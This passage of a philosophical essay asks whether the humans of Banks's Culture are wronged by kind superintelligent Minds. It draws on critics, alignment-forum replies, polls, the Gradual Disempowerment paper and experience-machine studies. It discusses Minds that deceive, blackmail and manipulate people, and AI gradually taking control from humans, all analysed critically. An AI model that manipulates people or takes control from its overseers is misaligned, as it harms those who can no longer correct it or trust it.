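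Tobias Carroll's complaint in Literary Hub is about Musk and hardly at all about the Culture. He calls Musk a "bad fan", the critic Emily Nussbaum's term for people who admire a work for the wrong reasons. Carroll finds it hard to reconcile Musk's politics with those of Banks, who cut up his passport in protest at the invasion of Iraq. His point about Musk is fair, but Musk's reading of the books doesn't affect how free or powerless the Culture's humans are.

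Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, replied to Amodei in a post called "Machina deus" on his blog, Continuations. He thinks the essay, for all its numbers and footnotes, expresses a longing to submit to gods. A reader who didn't know the novels, he writes, could take Amodei's last paragraphs to be simply about values, without realising that machine gods rule the society Amodei describes. Some of Wenger's evidence is slight. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom it associated with the words "loving grace", and it named Jesus Christ, which is an unsurprising answer and weak evidence about Amodei.

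Wenger describes life in the Culture as a paradise, but unlike the executives he notices "a vague sense of being played with" by a higher intelligence that people can't see into. That fits Gurgeh's situation, although the cable-car builder on Masaq' didn't seem to feel it. Wenger mainly warns the living against giving up their responsibilities, because gods, once called, "may be impossible to get rid of". So his objection concerns the people who would make the Minds, as Yudkowsky's partly did, and it would stand even if everyone born afterwards were content.

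Ferguson recommends reading Banks but dislikes the novels. He finds their contrast between beautiful people with clever machines and "Space Nazi adversaries" cartoonish. His example is the night-time tour of the Azadian capital, which he finds as crude as a picture of the Bronx by somebody who had never dared to go there. But the drone Flere-Imsaho, which also narrates the novel, chose what to show Gurgeh on that tour, at a moment when he was drifting towards the empire's values. Some of the crudeness may therefore be the drone's, and readers have reason to ask what it left out.

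Ferguson's deeper objection is that the Culture couldn't exist. He thinks AI is unlikely to produce limitless wealth or to share human priorities. He may be right, but that doesn't affect whether the Culture's citizens are wronged, since the question assumes kind machines and limitless wealth.

### Pets and chess engines

People who follow the AI alignment debate have examined this question in more depth than the executives or most of their critics. Boris the Brave's 2025 essay calling the Culture a dystopia drew a long series of replies on a forum they use.

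One reader replied that the Culture makes much more sense if its humans are the Minds' pets. They have interesting surroundings and excellent medical care, and a Mind that has to inconvenience them sends a polite apology. Like a family dog, they have affection and comfort but very little control over anything important. In this view, the *Grey Area* is a bad owner, and no other Mind cares enough to risk a fight over it. The reader thought something like this might be close to the best outcome we can hope for, and saw that as a reason to think carefully before building such machines.

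The comparison to pets fits how the Minds restrain one another, and it explains why the humans are safe although they are no longer useful. But owners decide what a dog eats, whether it breeds and when to put it down, while people in the Culture decide these things for themselves. They can also argue with a Hub, call a vote or move out.

In another reply, a reader accepted that the humans had lost a good deal of power but defended the arrangement. If your life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, the reader argued, you would want Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to choose your moves. In the reader's view, humans are too limited to make the largest decisions well, and a Culture in which they had the final say could not have won the Idiran War.

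This is a strong argument for letting machines choose the moves, but a player who uses Stockfish has already decided that he wants to win. A couple who hire an excellent architect would be foolish to overrule her about the foundations, but she would be overstepping if she decided that they should live in another town. Whether to fight the Idirans was more like choosing the town, because people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether peace was worth what they would have to give up for it. Humans in the Culture apparently did vote on that war, so the best defence of the Minds is that they asked first, which is a different argument from the one about chess.

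A third writer thought the Culture was about as good as life could get with superintelligences in charge, but that it would still disempower humans, which some people will never accept. The writer warned that a company about to impose such a future on everyone should expect them to resist, since many would regard it as worse than death and somebody might bomb the data centre. Whatever one thinks of the threat, the people alive when somebody switches the machines on have the clearest claim to a say.

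Another reader accepted that living like housecats would be pretty good but doubted that it was the best arrangement. A superintelligence could commit to staying out of human affairs except to stop other superintelligences. People would then do without most of its help, so one could look for an arrangement between that and the Culture. Yudkowsky wanted something similar. This idea casts some doubt on the claim that we must choose between being pets and being ruined, though nobody in the discussion worked out what the better arrangement would be.

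The most generous reply was that the novels are about unusual people whom the Culture allows to try out their eccentric values before they come home. On this account, the real purpose of Gurgeh's journey was to improve him, and toppling Azad was a pleasant side effect. Even if this account fits Gurgeh, it doesn't fit Horza, who never belonged to the Culture and dies fighting it, or Linter, who dies on Earth.

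### What the public thinks

General readers of Banks mostly express their opinions in comments and reviews, so we can't tell how common each opinion is. In *Trying to defeat the Culture*, a 2018 discussion on the website MetaFilter, one reader wrote that the Minds treat humans as we treat housecats, giving them "the run of the place" and expecting them to be entertaining and lovable. Twenty-one people marked the comment as a favourite, though some may just have thought it funny.

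Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, came closer to asking the right questions in *Life 3.0* (2017). He described a dozen possible outcomes of building superintelligence. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and most people are glad of it, much as in the Culture. A "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and Asimov's Machines come close to this. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, and they feel like animals in a zoo. Tegmark asked readers which outcome they preferred and whether they wanted humans or machines in control, and invited them to record their views online. Those who did had sought out a book or a website about AI, so their answers can't stand for everyone's.

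Pollsters have asked more representative samples about rule by AI. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to respondents' data. Fifty-one percent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of the British were against. In a 2019 survey by the same centre, only about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

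The wording may explain part of the gap. Someone fed up with politicians can enjoy the idea of replacing a few of them but may be warier of handing over the country. Neither question described an AI that was as reliable or kind as a Mind, so the answers don't show how many people would accept rule by one.

A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults found less enthusiasm, with 64 percent wanting developers either never to build superhuman AI or to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Read strictly, the requirement that it be controllable would rule out the Minds, which may be safe but which no human controls.

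None of these surveys asks about the Culture, or about whether people would have a complaint if machines looked after them well.

### Wanting to live there

One person who replied to Boris would "absolutely" live in the Culture, and thinks it better than our civilisation on almost any measure. But this reader also thinks the Culture is badly failing its citizens, who choose to die after a few centuries. The reader is appalled by this, blames social pressure, and would go only because they are confident they could resist it.

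Someone can also dislike the Culture without thinking that it wrongs its humans. Linter preferred Earth, but he didn't accuse the Minds of mistreating anyone.

The table separates the two questions.

| Reader | Main concern | Would they want something like it? | Do they think its people are wronged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Its values | Yes | Doesn't discuss it |
| Hassabis | Living alongside advanced AI | Apparently | Doesn't discuss it |
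| Musk | Plenty and optional work | Yes, though he says he dreams more of *Star Trek* | Doesn't discuss it |
| Boucher and McAvan | Who holds power | No | Close to yes |
| Wenger, in Continuations | Giving up responsibility | No | Not directly |
| Ferguson | Whether it is possible | No | Doesn't discuss it |
| The writer who compared humans to pets | Control | Only if nothing better is available | Implies it |
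| The writer who preferred the chess engine | Who decides best | Yes | Apparently not, despite the lost power |

The executives' praise is weak evidence that the Culture treats its people fairly, because they admire its plenty and its values, which people who think the citizens are wronged can admire too.

Pollsters could separate the two questions by asking each person both. They could first ask whether the person would move to an Orbital, given the chance. They could then describe a resident who has everything she needs but complains that the Minds can overrule her neighbours whenever they like, and ask whether her complaint is justified.

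## How far a story can support a verdict

If a survey described an Orbital and asked whether its residents had a fair complaint, the answers might depend on details irrelevant to the complaint. In a 1980 reply to John Searle, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of invented case an "intuition pump", a story built to draw out a judgement about a principle. He was describing Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word.

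In *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett admits he first meant the term as an insult. He says intuition pumps are "not arguments, they're stories", and that they work by making a reader feel that something is obvious. He still thinks they are fine if used correctly.

In his talk *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett recommends treating a story like an unfamiliar gadget and turning its knobs, changing one detail at a time to see whether the judgement survives. He credits this advice to the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. His example, in a part of the talk published by Big Think, is Mr. Puppet, whom evil scientists have designed to commit a crime. The story is meant to make readers conclude that he doesn't deserve punishment. Dennett first changes the scientists' evil intent. If a careless upbringing had given Mr. Puppet the same character, readers might pity him less.

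### Turning the knobs on the Culture

Most readers of the novels would say that the Minds wronged Gurgeh, and would be less sure about his neighbours on Chiark Orbital.

Suppose Special Circumstances always said what it wanted and took no for an answer. Gurgeh would then have no complaint, and neither would the citizens whom the plotters in *Excession* deceived, but his neighbours would be as powerless as before. A reader who no longer thinks the Culture wrongs its people in this version was objecting to the secret plots rather than the powerlessness.

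**The right to leave.** Suppose instead that the ship politely refuses to let Linter stay on Earth, because somebody will probably murder him there. Few other people would notice, since hardly anyone wants to go. Yet most readers would probably condemn the Minds, because they would have started using their power to stop people. Someone who counts only welfare has to weigh the refusal against the extra centuries Linter would live.

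If the Hub heard everyone's arguments about the cable cars and then decided for itself, the result might well be the same as in a vote. No vote in the novels goes against anything the Minds care about, so few outcomes would change in a Culture without votes. A reader who already thinks of the humans as pets will feel that little has been lost, while one who believes the humans really decided to fight the Idirans will find this Culture much worse. These two readers may agree about what matters and disagree about what the votes achieved.

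Cruel Minds would obviously wrong people, but they would also harm them, so we learn little from imagining them. It is more useful to change only the Minds' motive. Suppose the Hub treats its residents exactly as it does now, but only because looking after them takes almost no effort, and it will stop if it ever finds a better use for the Orbital.

This last change probably shifts the verdict most, although the residents' daily lives stay the same. A welfarist can explain why, since the residents' future is now much less safe. Pettit would say the Hub has no more power than before. A reader whose opinion changes completely was therefore relying on the Minds' good character all along, and Pettit thinks free people shouldn't have to rely on that.

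Changing one feature of a story can change how readers understand the others. A reader told that kind Minds forbid people to leave may suspect the Minds are hiding something, and will then be judging a different story from the one intended.

### If nobody makes the rulers kind

Banks simply decided that most Minds would be good and stay good for thousands of years. A novelist may do that, but the novels therefore can't show whether anybody could build such machines, or whether real ones would stay kind.

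*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies, and it doesn't assume that the machines are kind or even that they want power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people.

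About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because someone pays her for her own work. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on human workers and managers would lose business to firms that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what citizens thought. The companies could also spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

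Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less control over what the economy does. This might feel like living on an Orbital. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. The Minds' affection protects the Culture's humans from that, while people on Earth are protected by being needed, and AI might remove that protection without replacing it.

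This is an argument about incentives, without data from any society where the scenario has happened. It may also underrate how often people look after others whose work they don't need. Rich countries support their pensioners, for instance, though self-interest may play a part, since pensioners can vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Still, the scenario shows why Banks's assumption that the Minds are kind matters, because without that kindness the humans' comfort may not last.

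### Predictions and judgements of value

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky complained that whenever he brought up advanced AI, people started talking about *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Screenwriters choose events to make a good film, so those events are no guide to what is likely. The same is true of hopeful stories. Gurgeh wins when he plays the way the Culture lives, but Banks decided who would win, so the victory is not evidence that generous societies beat cruel ones.

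An imaginary fan in *Amputation of Destiny* uses this rule to dismiss the Minds' scheming as "mere fictional evidence". But Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds is a value judgement, not a prediction, so it can be right or wrong even if nobody ever builds a Mind.

The retired teacher whose nephew moved her savings is also fictional, but we can judge that he wronged her as confidently as if she were real. A case used this way has to be possible and clearly described, but it need not be likely. The judgement applies only to cases that share the features it depends on. A verdict on the Minds would apply to a real ruler as capable and kind as they are, but not to a company that merely promised its machines would be.

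### What a novelist has to distort

Banks needed trouble for his plots, so readers see far more blackmail than a citizen would. In an essay, Boris the Brave points out a distortion in the other direction. Most of the novels follow members of the Culture, who accept its values, so a reader shouldn't believe their broad claims about it unless events confirm them. The narrator of *The Player of Games* is the drone that blackmailed the novel's hero. A commenter on the essay thought that people start out seeing the Culture as the bad guys, because most of the first novel follows its enemy. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

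Boris also refuses to explain anything in the books by what the story needed. He therefore calls Special Circumstances a sham, since the Minds could make artificial bodies that would outperform every human agent in the novels. He may be right about what the Minds could make, but a simpler explanation for the human agents is that readers like human heroes. If the Minds could have sent a machine to play Azad, blackmailing Gurgeh was pointless as well as wrong, and Banks included it because a novel about a machine playing a board game would have been dull.

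An author also can't write a mind cleverer than his own. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised this problem when discussing Subliming. One called it "a big literary dodge" that let Banks avoid writing about machines that keep making themselves cleverer. Another replied that Banks couldn't write superintelligences because he had "only a human brain to run them on".

The same limit affects how the Minds treat people. The Hub's answer to Ziller about climbers is only as good as Banks could make it, and a human novelist devised the trap for Gurgeh. A real superintelligence might have found an honest way to recruit him, or a dishonest one that no reader would recognise as manipulation.

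### The experience machine

Readers may judge even a fair description unfairly, because they already have lives to compare it with. The best evidence on this comes from another thought experiment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they want while they float in a tank, believing it is all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. Many philosophers took this refusal to disprove hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Like the question about the Culture, Nozick's sets comfort against something else people say they value.

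Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, then asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

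In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave New Zealand students Nozick's original question or one of several variations. In one variation, the students advised a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and had been much happier there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed that story so that the stranger would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults about entering the machine themselves, and told some of them that their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own.

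| Experiment | What people imagined | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | In the machine already, real life unknown | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | In the machine already, really in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | In the machine already, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's original question | 79 | 84% |
| Weijers, 2013 | A stranger, happier in the machine | About 80 | 45% |
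| Rowland, 2017 | A stranger, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | A place in the machine for oneself | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 32% |

If people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they value reality, most of them should want to leave once they learn they are inside. In De Brigard's study only about half said they would, even when their real life was one of wealth in Monaco. He attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. But his groups were so small that the gap between 54 and 50 percent is one student, and he never asked them Nozick's original question, whether they would enter the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives his result as 13 percent without mentioning that those participants were told their real life was in prison,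 which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

Status quo bias is fairly well established. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two preregistered experiments, each with just over 300 Americans, that found it in three of four ordinary decisions, such as how to invest money. It is less clear how much of the reluctance to plug in to Nozick's experience machine this bias explains. Changing Nozick's story let Weijers raise the share of people favouring the machine by about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions added 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger an even start added the other 12.

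Many people also ignored the rules of the story. Among the students who refused Nozick's offer, 34 percent gave reasons that contradicted its terms, such as a fear that the machine would break down. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers in 2018, they made such mistakes about as often as everyone else.

Rowland's result, that nearly everyone preferred reality when the stranger would be just as happy there, supports Nozick less than it seems to. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets out Weijers's objection to such cases. Let *x* be the value of the stranger's experiences, *y* the value that contact with reality would have if it mattered, and *p* the probability that only experiences matter. The machine is worth *x* and real life is worth *x* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which is larger unless *p* is exactly 1. Even someone 99 percent sure that only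 experiences matter should therefore choose real life.

Weijers's 2018 results suggest that attachment to one's present life isn't always a bias. The share of people who thought they should plug into an experience machine rose from 42 to 68 percent when, in the scenario, family and friends had already done so. A woman who turns down a happier life to stay with her sister isn't mistaken about what matters to her.

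### Testing the Culture in the same way

Readers on Earth have elections and short lives, so they notice the power they would lose on an Orbital, while someone born there might notice the risks of elections. Researchers could test how much the starting point matters by giving people different ones.

One group would imagine that a ship had offered them a place on an Orbital. A second would imagine that they had always lived on one, and that its Hub now offered to let the human residents govern. The residents would make mistakes, and people's lives would be shorter. A third group would advise a stranger who had spent half her life under each arrangement. In every version, friends and family would come too, so that nobody refused just to stay near them.

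Every participant would choose a life and then judge the resident's complaint about the Hub. Choosing a say in government must require a sacrifice, unlike choosing reality in Rowland's story, so researchers could ask participants how many of their four hundred years they would give up for a vote that the Hub couldn't overrule. Participants should also explain their answers, so that researchers could count separately those who didn't believe the Minds were kind. Each version would need nearly 400 people to reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent, far more than De Brigard had.

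If the first group wouldn't move and the second wouldn't take power, both might just be keeping what they had, in which case their choices would be weak evidence of what a say in government is worth. But if both groups thought the resident's complaint was fair, nobody could easily dismiss it as a habit of people who grew up with elections.
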